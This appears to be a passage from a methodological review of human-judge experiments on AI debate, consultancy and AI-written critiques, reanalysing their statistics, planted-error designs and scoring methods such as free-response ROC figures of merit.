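The main obstacle is that the 250 human sessions contain only 49 wrong answers, too few to estimate so many variances well. Because the same two or three people argued all the sessions about a story, it would also be hard to separate the story's difficulty from the skill of the person arguing for the wrong answer. Analysing the judges' probabilities instead of right and wrong answers would help a little, because it would distinguish a judge who ends at 55% from one who ends at 95%. Where the data can't determine a variance, the analyst could report how the p-value changes across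 a range of plausible values. Even a fairly small story effect would matter. If accuracy varied between stories with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the stories that were hard in debate differed from those that were hard in consultancy, the original p-value of 0.04 would rise to about 0.05.

Khan and colleagues' published judgments suit this kind of analysis better. About five judges answered each question in each of the four conditions, so a statistical model can estimate how much the advantage of debate varies between questions. It still could not separate variation between transcripts from residual variation, because no two judges read the same transcript.

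## Debate experiments in which judges start from their own beliefs

In the debates about hidden stories, judges began with little reason to prefer either answer. Human overseers will often already have an opinion, and it may be wrong. Two experiments tested whether debate helps people who start with an opinion. Carro and colleagues asked judges about technologies that most people know little about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many people hold strong views. Both teams asked judges for an answer before and after the AI help.

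### One debate per judge

Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten topics, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Each topic has one general pair and ten narrower pairs. The general pair on supersonic aircraft is about whether humans have built reliable ones. In one of the narrower pairs, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false statement is that the government supported exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable.

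Each participant chose between the two general statements, then between two narrower ones, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They answered again after three rounds of debate or consultancy by Claude Opus 4.5. The 507 participants were paid online volunteers. Each took part in one of five conditions and saw only one debate or consultancy.

| Condition | Judges | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Adjusted p |
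|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 | 0.028 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 | 1.0 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the judges who changed their answer. If debate were as likely to mislead people as to correct them, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 4 would occur about 0.3% of the time. The p-value in the table is higher because Carro and colleagues adjusted it for the number of tests they ran.

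In another condition, 89 judges read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues note that this is similar to the 57.6% in the other debate condition, and take it as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. But their 95% interval for the difference between the two conditions runs from −15 to +13 points, so most of the benefit could have disappeared without the experiment detecting it.

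This design prevents judges from carrying anything over from an earlier debate, because each judge sees only one. Because the topics were unfamiliar, about half the participants started with the right general belief, so the experiment could detect whether debate misled people as well as whether it corrected them. Using a new judge for every reading is also statistically efficient, because a careless judge affects only one reading instead of twenty.

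The drawback is that one answer per judge isn't enough to separate skill from luck. In the general formula for an assistance effect, the judge-by-condition variance can't be separated from the residual, so the experiment can't show whether debate helps everyone a little or helps some people a lot while confusing others. It also provides no estimate of judge variance for planning a study in which each judge reads many cases. Its results apply to people judging their first debate, who may do worse than practised overseers.

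### Each judge as their own control

Asking the same person twice removes much of the noise from differences in what people already know. If the judges are treated as independent, the debate group's gain of 16.3 points has a standard error of 4.9 points. Comparing 92 unaided judges with 92 others who read debates would have given a standard error of 7.3 points, and reducing it to 4.9 would have taken about 200 judges in each group. The design helps less when first answers are poor predictors of final ones. In the consultancy group they hardly predicted them at all, and the standard error of the change was 7.3 points, against 7.9 for separate groups.

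But people may also change their answers because they have had longer to think, or because they were guessing and guess differently the second time. *High prevalence of potential biases threatens the interpretation of trials*, a review of medical trials, points out that researchers can't tell from a change within one group whether the treatment caused it.

The debate group also began at 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its rise may be regression to the mean, as it was for the weaker radiologists who appeared to gain more from AI.

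Two other conditions in Carro and colleagues' study can serve as a check. Judges in these conditions read a debate and answered again before discussing the question with other people or with AI models. Up to that second answer, they had done the same task as the 92 judges in the main debate condition. The group sizes below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Judges who read a debate | Number | Right before | Right after | Gain (points) |
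|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main debate condition | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 16.3 |
| Before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 11.0 |
| Before discussion with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 3.8 |
| All three | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 10.2 |

The headline gain is the largest of the three, and it comes from the group with the lowest initial accuracy. The combined gain of 10 points is a better estimate. It is also stronger evidence that accuracy rises after a debate, since 58 judges changed from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong (unadjusted p = 0.0003).

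### Comparing debate with consultancy directly

Carro and colleagues summarise their main result by saying that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. This pattern alone doesn't show that debate is better than consultancy, because a significant gain in one group and a nonsignificant change in another don't establish a difference between the groups.

*Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used* (Bland and Altman, 2011) illustrates the mistake with a trial of an "anti-ageing" cream. Wrinkles improved significantly in the cream group (p = 0.013) but not in the placebo group (p = 0.11). The researchers concluded that the cream worked, even though the difference between the two groups was not significant.

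Suppose two treatments are equally good, and each group has a probability P of showing a significant improvement. The chance that exactly one of them does is

P × (1 − P) + (1 − P) × P = 2P(1 − P)

At P = 0.5 this is 50%, ten times the usual false-positive rate. In one of Bland and Altman's simulations, with 30 people in each group and identical treatments, 37% of trials produced one significant and one nonsignificant result.

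The debate experiment isn't as bad as the cream trial, because accuracy in consultancy fell slightly. However, the 95% interval for that change runs from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 12, so it overlaps the interval for debate's gain, which starts at 7. A direct comparison is still necessary, but the main text gives one only for the two debate conditions.

An analyst can calculate debate's advantage from the published figures in three ways. The simplest is to compare the groups' final accuracy, which ignores where they started. The second is to compare their changes in accuracy, which gives the group that started lower full credit for catching up. The third is to compare judges who gave the same first answer, by calculating debate's advantage separately for those who started right and those who started wrong, then averaging the two using the same weights for both conditions.

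| Measure | Main debate condition minus consultancy (points) | p | All 324 debate judges minus consultancy (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 8.9 | 0.24 | 9.9 | 0.11 |
| Change in accuracy | 18.8 | 0.03 | 12.7 | 0.11 |
| Final accuracy, adjusted for first answer | 12.2 | 0.08 | 10.5 | 0.08 |

When only the main debate condition is analyzed, whether the result is significant depends on the choice of measure. More than half of the 18.8-point difference between the groups' changes comes from their different starting points. *Bias, precision and statistical power of analysis of covariance* describes a general consensus among trial statisticians that an analysis adjusted for important baseline differences should take precedence. The reason, according to *MA‐cont:pre/post effect size*, is that final scores ignore the baseline, while change scores ignore how strongly the baseline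 predicts the outcome. Both papers deal with continuous measurements, but the argument also applies to right-or-wrong answers.

Debate leads by 10 to 12 points on the adjusted measure, similar to its lead in the hidden-story experiments. The 95% interval with all 324 judges runs from −1 to 22 points, and none of these p-values is corrected for the paper's other comparisons. The evidence favours debate, but less strongly than the contrast between p-values of 0.028 and 1.0 suggests.

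Splitting the judges by their first answer also shows where the advantage came from.

| First answer | Right after debate (main condition) | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 34 of 38 (89%) | 23 of 41 (56%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

Debate's whole advantage over consultancy came from judges who started with the right answer and kept it. It did not correct a larger share of wrong answers. The same pattern appears across all 324 debate judges, with 84% keeping a right answer and 35% correcting a wrong one. A plausible explanation is that people tend to follow a lone consultant even when the consultant is wrong, whereas in a debate somebody always defends the right answer. This split by initial answer is exploratory and the groups are small, but it matters for anyone hoping that debate will change an overseer's mistaken views. After the debate, judges with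 a wrong general belief were right only 44% of the time.

Adjusting for judges' first answers cannot remove other differences between the conditions. Carro and colleagues describe random assignment to the narrower claims, but they ran the conditions as separate studies. Average pay was £16.93 an hour for the main debate condition and £11.48 for consultancy. Consultancy judges questioned the consultant, while debate judges read a finished transcript. About 690 people took part in all, and the researchers excluded some for failing an attention check that came after the debate or consultancy. If the two formats differ in how well they hold people's attention, those exclusions could have left different kinds of people in each group.

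### A hundred questions from ten topics

Before the experiment, Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 participants. They assumed a "medium" effect, which by convention means half a standard deviation in a simple comparison of two conditions. For right-or-wrong answers with accuracy near 50%, that is a difference of 25 percentage points, but the earlier debate experiments had found differences of about 10 points. With 92 judges in one condition and 80 in the other, the chance of detecting a true 10-point difference in final accuracy is about 26%. An 80% chance would need about 390 judges in each condition.

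Even that calculation counts only participants. The hundred narrower questions come from ten topics, and Carro and colleagues told the debaters to keep to the general true or false position throughout, so a judge who becomes convinced that supersonic airliners existed can answer all ten questions about them. If the evidence on one topic is especially easy to explain in a debate, the results on all ten of its questions will favour debate.

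Suppose, for illustration, that accuracy varies across topics with a standard deviation of 10 points, independently in each condition. Topics then take the place of cases in the general formula, and they contribute 2 × 0.1² / 10 = 0.002 to the variance of the difference, equivalent to a standard error of 4.5 points. Variances add, so the standard error of the difference in final accuracy rises from 7.6 points to about 8.7.

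The same variation would weaken the before-and-after result more, because its standard error is smaller to begin with. If "before" and "after" are the two conditions, the standard error of the 16.3-point gain rises from 4.9 to about 6.5. The gain would still be significant before the adjustment for multiple tests (p = 0.01), but probably not after it, since the adjustment raised the original p-value about tenfold.

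As in any study with few cases, adding judges can't solve this problem. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference requires a standard error of at most about 3.6 points, and the ten topics alone would contribute 4.5.

For their AI judges, Carro and colleagues report an intraclass correlation (the share of the variation in answers that lies between topics) of at most 0.04. They describe judgments on the same topic as nearly uncorrelated and use tests that treat them as independent. But when accuracy is near 50%, the variance of a right-or-wrong answer is 0.25, so a correlation of 0.04 corresponds to a variance between topics of 0.01, or a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A correlation that sounds negligible can therefore be as large as the one in the illustration. Human judgments may also vary more between topics than AI judgments do, because people are more likely to have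 heard of some technologies and not others.

The only interval for human judges that accounts for variation between topics comes from the condition with a different final question. It runs from 49% to 67%, almost the same as an interval that treats the judges as independent. This is mildly reassuring, but ten topics are too few to measure that variation well, and such intervals tend to be slightly too narrow with so few groups.

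In all ten topics, the true general statement is the one that credits science with more progress, for example that black holes have been photographed, exoplanets confirmed or quantum computers built. A participant who always picked the statement implying more progress would get nearly every question right, so a debate that only made people more optimistic about technology would raise measured accuracy. A larger sample of similar topics wouldn't fix this. Adding topics where the statement implying more progress is false would show whether judges had become better at telling true claims from false ones.

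Some of the reference answers may also be wrong. Carro and colleagues took the true statements from sources such as NASA, but acknowledge as a limitation that no specialist checked them. Whether 3D printing has "enabled" the fabrication of human organs, for example, depends on what counts as an organ.

### Votes and discussions

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They sorted 216 judges into 72 groups of three, so that all members of a group had read the same debate, and took the majority answer as the group's. Group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it (p = 0.028). With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The judges came from the other debate conditions, so these results are not independent confirmation that debate works.

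Real discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked to one another and 62.2% afterwards, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Carro and colleagues tested this condition by treating each chat room as a unit, because people in the same room influence one another. A similar test with each topic as a unit would have suited the single-judge conditions.

### Strong beliefs about COVID-19

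Rahman and colleagues wanted judges whose beliefs might interfere with their judgment. They surveyed 650 people and selected 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective. An AI model matched factual claims to the survey questions, so that the judges assessed claims related to their own views. Unlike the technology questions, this set included both true and false claims, in balanced numbers.

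All 68 people judged claims with a consultant, averaging 6.6 claims each. Later, 51 of them judged claims after a debate, averaging 8.8 each. Each condition produced 448 sessions.

| Condition | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy | 68 | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Final accuracy was 10 points higher with debate than with consultancy. If the sessions were independent, the standard error would be 3.2 points, and the difference would remain significant until the standard error passed 5.1. Variation between judges and claims could therefore increase the standard error by much more than in the 2023 hidden-story experiment before the difference lost significance. Debate also beat consultancy on climate claims, with leads of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

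The choice of judges is a bigger concern than the standard error. Rahman and colleagues picked the 51 debate judges from the consultancy group for thoughtful engagement and well-explained reasoning. That makes sense for studying careful overseers, but it gave the debate condition better judges, who had also already practised on several claims. The two groups had similar starting accuracies, 63.2% and 61.4%, which shows that they knew about equally much beforehand, but the debate judges were selected for how well they dealt with arguments. Using each judge as their own control removes differences in prior knowledge but not in the ability to use help.

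Part of this problem would be easy to fix with the existing data, by comparing the 51 people's debates with their own consultancy sessions. Separating the effect of debate from the effect of practice would require a new experiment in which half the judges had the debates first.

Rahman and colleagues used mixed-effects models with a random intercept for each judge, but no random slopes and no term for claims. They used these models mainly to test whether prior beliefs change the effect of debate. Debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views and 4.7 among sceptics, but the difference between these leads was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

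The two experiments' results are most similar on confidence. In Carro and colleagues' consultancy condition, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly. In the main debate condition, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and accuracy improved. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the truth, where lower is better. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by answering 50% every time.

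## Experiments with AI-written critiques

In most critique experiments, the judge produces a list of flaws with help from an AI system's list. A debate verdict is either right or wrong, but to evaluate a list of flaws, someone has to decide which flaws are real and whether a longer list means better judgment.

### Flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI contractors a long text and a summary of one aspect of it, and asked them for as many criticisms of the summary as they could find. Assisted contractors also saw up to eight criticisms from a language model and could adopt any of them with a click. Some summaries came from the model, some from a person working honestly, and some from the same person trying to hide a flaw. Six contractors worked on each question, one for each combination of summary type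 and condition (with or without assistance).

Contractors with AI assistance made about 50% more criticisms than those without it in roughly the same time, possibly because they accepted whatever the model offered. In an earlier trial, contractors made an average of 0.74 criticisms per summary without help, 1.06 when the model offered four criticisms, and 1.31 when it offered eight.

The misleading summaries are a better test because their writers knew what was wrong with them. Each writer judged whether other contractors had found the hidden flaw and whether those contractors' criticisms were valid. The last row of the table below is derived from the two rows above it.

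| Misleading summaries | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid criticisms per summary | 0.23 | 0.39 |

Contractors made about 70% more invalid criticisms. They also made more valid ones, so the share of criticisms that were valid hardly changed.

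Saunders and colleagues don't state how many contractors or summaries were involved in their account of the experiment. They give a standard error of 5 points for each detection rate, which is what 80 to 100 independent readings would produce. With those standard errors, the 18-point gain has a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 32 points. Their error bars come either from resampling whole passages, which accounts for variation between cases, or from a plain standard error. Neither method accounts for differences between contractors.

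The researchers chose this task partly because they expected it to show an effect most easily. They had first asked people to compare answers, and treated the combined opinion of five unassisted people as correct. Human-written critiques improved accuracy significantly, but the gain from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. As in the chest X-ray experiment, using unassisted people's judgments as the standard may understate how much the assistant helps.

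### Bugs in code

Two years later, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to find bugs. In McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed code that ChatGPT had written, spending about 50 minutes on each answer. Assisted contractors received a review form that already contained CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete.

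Other contractors from the same pool then compared four reviews of the same code without knowing who wrote them. They saw a description of a known bug and rated whether each review mentioned it, missed other serious problems, contained nitpicks or invented a bug. They also gave each review an overall rating.

On bugs that a person had previously found in ChatGPT's answers, raters preferred the assisted review to the unassisted one 60.4% of the time. The paper gives a 69% interval of 58.0% to 62.8%, which implies a 95% interval of about 56% to 65%. It doesn't state how many contractors or programs took part, or whether its bootstrap resampled comparisons, programs or people. About 400 independent comparisons would produce an interval this narrow. The result is fairly robust to clustering, because the true standard error would have to be more than twice as large for the preference to lose statistical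 significance.

However, a preferred review isn't necessarily more accurate. People using CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive reviews than people working alone, but they also included more nitpicks and invented bugs. CriticGPT working alone produced even more of both.

McAleese and colleagues also directly tested whether critiques make people more accurate. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. An early critic's comments on both solutions did not significantly help. The researchers suspect the critic was too weak, because they had sampled many solutions to find such difficult pairs but generated only one critique of each solution.

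It is unclear whether a third result shows better judgment. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it flagged a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that badly. The 24% covers only answers CriticGPT flagged, so the gap combines the effect of reading a critique with the effect of selecting suspicious answers.

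### Developers who reported more issues but found no more planted ones

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 issues in 12 short programs. They analyzed 72 reviews by 29 developers, most of whom reviewed two or three programs, each in a different condition. For each program, the developer worked alone, started from a ChatGPT review, or started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had written these complete reviews themselves but presented them as automatic.

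| | No AI | ChatGPT review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of issues reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found, typical review | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Two of the researchers checked each review against the list of planted issues. Two outside developers rated the planted issues as more serious, on average, than the additional ones ChatGPT raised. Reviewers with ChatGPT's help therefore produced longer reviews but didn't find more of the serious problems. ChatGPT also didn't save them time or make them more confident.

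The ChatGPT reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. If developers had kept those issues and searched as thoroughly as they did alone, they would have found about 70%, assuming that people and ChatGPT miss issues independently. Instead, they concentrated on the lines ChatGPT had commented on. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing developers the AI review only after they have submitted their own comments.

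Each data point was one planted issue in one review. A logistic regression adjusted for the program, the type of issue and the developer's experience, but had no random effects for developers or issues. Even so, its 95% interval is wide. If developers find 50% of issues alone, the interval runs from 33% to 66% with ChatGPT's help, so the experiment doesn't show that the help was useless. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a workplace study of 4,335 proposed code changes, in which developers acted on many AI comments but also reported faulty and irrelevant ones.

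*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy on exam questions with known answers. The 32 participants, mostly professional data annotators, got 22 of 64 English questions right alone and 38 when they saw two answers from a small AI model. Adding two AI critiques of those answers raised the score to 43, but adding critiques of the critiques lowered it to 41. On two sets of results for 64 maths questions, the critiques added only one or two correct answers, and critiques of the critiques again lowered the score. Most of the benefit came from seeing the AI's answers, and 64 questions are too few to measure what the critiques added.

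### Finding more flaws and raising more false alarms

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 programs, 20 of which contain a serious bug.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy programs identified, of 20 | 10 | 14 |
| False alarms, of 80 sound programs | 8 | 20 |
| Correct verdicts, of 100 | 82 | 74 |

With assistance, the reviewer finds four more bugs but raises 12 more false alarms, and so gives eight fewer correct verdicts. An experiment that counted only the bugs found would show a 40% improvement. The assistance is worthwhile only if missing a bug is more than three times as harmful as raising a false alarm. If half the programs had bugs and the reviewer's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, assistance would instead raise accuracy, from 70% to 72.5%.

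The reviewer could have found those extra bugs without AI by being more suspicious. If suspicion follows the usual bell-curve model, an unassisted reviewer who lowered the threshold for flagging a program enough to find 14 bugs would raise about 18 false alarms. In this example, the reviewer is slightly worse at telling buggy programs from sound ones with the assistant than without it.

Real AI critics show the same trade-off. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of 20 computer architecture papers. The more of the human reviewers' comments the AI recovered on a paper, the more points it tended to raise that no human had raised.

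For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran 11 AI configurations on them, without human judges. The best configuration found 71 errors but made 512 comments, and the worst found 30 with 125 comments. Litvak didn't measure false positives, so it is unknown how many of the best configuration's roughly 440 other comments were correct. The same model with its reasoning setting turned off made 192 more comments and found five fewer errors. Because a reviewer has to read and check every comment, ranking the configurations by errors found can't show which would help a reviewer most.

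### Radiology's methods for several findings in one case

An ordinary ROC study collects one rating per case. If a scan shows a tumour in the left lung and the judge gives it a high rating because of a harmless shadow in the right, the rating still counts as a success. A reviewer who rejects a buggy program for the wrong reason would also be counted as correct.

In a localisation ROC (LROC) study, the judge gives each case an overall rating and marks the most suspicious place. A positive case counts as detected only if the mark is in the right place. The area under the LROC curve is the chance that the judge rates a random positive case above a random negative one and also marks the right place. This works when each case has at most one flaw.

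In a free-response ROC (FROC) study, the judge marks any number of places and rates each mark. Before the study, the analyst defines how close a mark must be to a true lesion to count as a hit, such as inside its outline or within a fixed distance of its centre. Any other mark is a false mark. If several marks hit the same lesion, only the highest rating counts. Lucky marks can count as hits if the rule is too loose, and marks from judges who saw the lesion but clicked beside it can count as false if the rule is too strict. For code, the rule could require a mark to fall within a set range of lines.

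The FROC curve plots the share of lesions found against the average number of false marks per case. That number has no upper limit, so the area under the curve isn't a convenient summary. Dev Chakraborty and Kevin Berbaum proposed a widely used alternative in 2004, which compares every true flaw with every clean case:

figure of merit = total points / (number of flaws × number of clean cases)

Each comparison of a flaw with a clean case earns one point if the judge rated the flaw above the highest false mark on the clean case, half a point for a tie, and nothing otherwise. Flaws and clean cases that the judge didn't mark get the lowest possible rating. In an invented example, a judge reviews four clean programs and two programs that contain four bugs in total. A dash means no mark.

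| | Ratings of the four bugs | Highest false mark on each clean program | Figure of merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 80, 50, –, – | –, –, 30, 60 | 9/16 = 0.56 |
| With AI | 80, 70, 40, – | –, 50, 60, 75 | 8.5/16 = 0.53 |

Without AI, the bug rated 80 ranks above all four clean programs, earning four points, and the bug rated 50 ranks above three, earning three. Each missed bug ties with two clean programs and earns one point, for a total of nine. With AI, the judge finds another bug but also wrongly marks more clean programs as buggy, and does so more confidently, which lowers the total by more than the extra bug raises it.

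This version leaves out false marks on the buggy programs, but another version includes them. It also gives programs with many bugs more influence, which a weighted version corrects.

The figure of merit is a single number for each judge and condition, so it can replace the AUC in an OR analysis that uses the jackknife. The jackknife must leave out a whole program at a time, with all its bugs and marks, because a judge's marks on one program are related. Leaving out the last clean program, for example, changes the two figures above to 0.667 and 0.625. The F test then works as before. Hillis and Schartz say their sample-size program can handle free-response and localisation measures.

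This method requires a confidence rating for every comment. Saunders and colleagues collected severity ratings, which don't measure confidence, since a reviewer can be unsure whether a critical flaw exists.

### Flaws without a location and incomplete lists

Some flaws cannot be tied to a specific passage, such as a circular argument or the omission of an essential disclosure. All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's benchmark were omissions. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) checks whether comments concern the same paragraph, but two comments on one paragraph can be about different problems.

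For such flaws, the experimenter has to match comments by meaning. A written description of each flaw should state what a comment must identify to count as a hit. Adjudicators who don't know which condition produced a comment then compare it with the descriptions. In McAleese and colleagues' study, raters agreed more often on whether a review mentioned a described bug than on whether it contained nitpicks, so hits are easier to score reliably than false alarms. Because adjudicators differ, at least two should assess the same comments to show how much the result depends on who scored them.

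If the list of known flaws may be incomplete, a comment that matches none of them may still be correct. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* counted AI comments as false alarms if no human reviewer had made them, which penalises the AI for finding problems that people missed. Experts can instead assess the comments one by one, as 45 scientists did in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026).

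Experts can confirm the flaws that someone reported but can't count the ones everyone missed, so the total number of flaws is unknown. Suppose unassisted judges find 10 confirmed flaws in a set of documents and assisted judges find 14. The assisted detection rate is 1.4 times the unassisted rate whatever the total is, because both rates are divided by it. But the gain in percentage points depends on the total, and is 20 points if there are 20 flaws and 4 points if there are 100.

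The free-response figure of merit also needs clean cases, but few essays or research papers are certain to have no flaws. An experimenter could plant flaws in a document and use the original as the comparison. A comment would then count as a false mark only if adjudicators had rejected it.

### Planted errors in the AI's own advice

Judges also need to notice when the critic is wrong. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested this by planting errors in an AI system's advice. Twelve experts scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, first alone and then with the AI's scores and explanations. In the second round, they also rated their agreement with each AI score from 1 to 5. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and the analysis includes 26 of these changes.

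Experts caught 44% of the planted errors, counting an agreement rating of 1 or 2 as a catch. They also rejected 10% of the 80 unaltered scores that were close to the reference answer. An average expert therefore made about 11 correct objections and 8 mistaken ones. That ratio depends on errors being common, as in an enriched radiology study. About a quarter of the scores compared were wrong. If only 5% were wrong, mistaken objections would outnumber correct ones by about four to one.

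The agreement ratings separated planted errors from correct scores with an AUC of 0.77 (95% interval 0.74 to 0.80). Dong and colleagues computed this interval by resampling whole videos, which accounts for correlation between judgments of the same video, but they don't give such intervals for the 44% and 10%. Their method also treats the 12 experts as fixed. Since every expert judged every video, an OR analysis of the experts' separate AUCs could extend the result to new experts.

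With the AI's unaltered advice, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on the five-point scale. But the researcher who set the reference scores had seen the AI's comments. The improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points when measured against references based only on the experts' unassisted ratings. The experiment also had no control group that scored the videos twice without AI. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned trial with 50 students that would include a comparable control group. After submitting their own review of a manuscript, students will either receive AI feedback or continue alone for the same length of time. The trial will measure how many major problems they find and how many major concerns they raise mistakenly.

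### How planted errors differ from natural ones

Experimenters who plant errors know where they are, but planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Dong and colleagues kept only errors that experts could verify from the video itself. In one biology video, the narrator placed DNA replication in the wrong stage of the cell cycle, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation until the AI pointed out the mistake. Experts who lack this kind of knowledge would probably catch fewer than 44% of AI errors that depend on it.

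In McAleese and colleagues' study, the planted bugs were harder to find and more severe than the natural ones. Contractors had to plant bugs that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The natural bugs were ones that a person had already caught, so they excluded the bugs people overlook, which matter most for oversight. The basic version of CriticGPT was trained mostly on planted bugs and learned to ignore types of error that were rare among them, so its results on planted bugs probably overstate how much it would help with natural ones.

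Planting an error can also leave clues to where it is. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), people checked 50 contradictions that an AI model had inserted into research papers, and judged that 34% did not fit the surrounding sentences. Some planted errors may not be errors. Reviewers for *Tampered ML* (2026) first choose the sounder of two experimental designs, then learn what the planted flaw was and rate it as valid, ambiguous or invalid. Both checks take little enough work to run before a study begins.

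Experimenters often plant many errors in a few documents, so counting errors can make a study look larger than it is. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, ran an AI code reviewer three times on each of eight cases. No difference between versions of the reviewer remained significant after a correction for repeated runs on the same case. A sign test on these cases can reach significance only if at least six of them differ between versions, all in the same direction. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) groups repeated attempts by planted error, giving 145 clusters. This accounts for some errors being easier to find than others, but results for errors in the same manuscript may still be related.

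## Assisted judges compared with the AI alone

An assisted judge can be more accurate than an unaided one without using any judgment. If an AI system is right on 75% of cases and a person alone is right on 55%, the person gains 20 percentage points by copying every answer. An overseer who does this adds nothing, because they catch none of the AI's mistakes. An experiment's ability to detect this problem depends on what it compares assisted judges with.

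### What each comparison answers

| Assisted judges compared with | Question |
|---|---|
| Unaided judges | Does the help make people more accurate? |
| The AI alone | Is it better to let a person decide than to accept the AI's answer? |
| The better of the two | Does the combination beat whichever would have done best alone? |
| Judges with an adviser who is right half the time | Does this form of help protect people from a misleading adviser? |

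Researchers call it augmentation when assisted judges do better than unaided judges, and synergy when they do better than both unaided judges and the AI alone. Augmentation may be all that matters when a person has to make the decision anyway. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), for example, unaided reviewers did worse than the AI on every legal requirement they checked. Reviewers gained more from the AI's correct advice than they lost from its incorrect advice.

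Consultancy, the usual comparison for debate, is easy to beat because always agreeing with the consultant gives only 50% accuracy. Real overseers will usually believe the AI is right more often than not, so they have a reason to defer to it. Recchia and colleagues therefore used "open consultancy", in which the AI argues for the answer it chooses. In 2025 they knew of no published experiment in which an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

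### Four questions each, with the AI right on three

For their Study 1, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online. Each person answered four two-choice questions: one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The questions came from a pool of 192, so about four people answered each one. People gave a probability for each answer, questioned GPT-3.5, and then gave their final probabilities. Each person's set included exactly three questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

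Judges' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but the AI alone scored 75% (p = 0.007). The assistance therefore succeeded on the table's first comparison, with unassisted judges, but not on the second, with the AI alone.

The p-value comes from a test on people's accuracy, so it supports a claim about new people answering the same questions. The shortfall would no longer be significant for new questions if true accuracy varied enough between questions of the same kind (those the AI got right, or those it got wrong). By a rough calculation, the standard deviation would have to be about 22 points.

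People were right in 72 of the 192 sessions (38%) where the AI's direct answer was wrong. That implies they were right in about 82% of the other sessions, so they rejected about 18% of the AI's correct answers. Because correct answers were three times as common as wrong ones, correcting the AI's mistakes added 9 percentage points to its accuracy, while rejecting its correct answers removed 13. An overseer might still accept this loss if missing an AI error does much more harm than rejecting a correct answer.

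The researchers read all 72 of those conversations. In 40, people had caught the AI contradicting itself or had pieced together the answer by questioning it in different ways. In 20, the AI had argued for the right answer this time. An AI's accuracy when asked once therefore only imperfectly predicts what it will tell judges, so experimenters should record what it told each one.

Half the participants read the AI's arguments for both answers before talking to it. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the other half. Only the group that hadn't read the arguments did significantly worse than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time. This doesn't show that the arguments helped, because the 95% interval for the 4-point difference between the groups runs from about −2 to 10.

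An exploratory analysis found that people who had read both arguments were more accurate when the AI was wrong (p < 0.001). A likely reason is that they moved less towards the AI's answer in general. Recchia and colleagues also tested whether the arguments made people better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and found no significant effect.

### How the AI's accuracy can reverse the result

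The same rates imply different results for a more or less accurate AI. The table below assumes that people accept 82% of the AI's correct answers and correct 38% of its mistakes, however accurate it is. It also assumes that their unaided accuracy is 55%, both on questions the AI gets right and on those it gets wrong.

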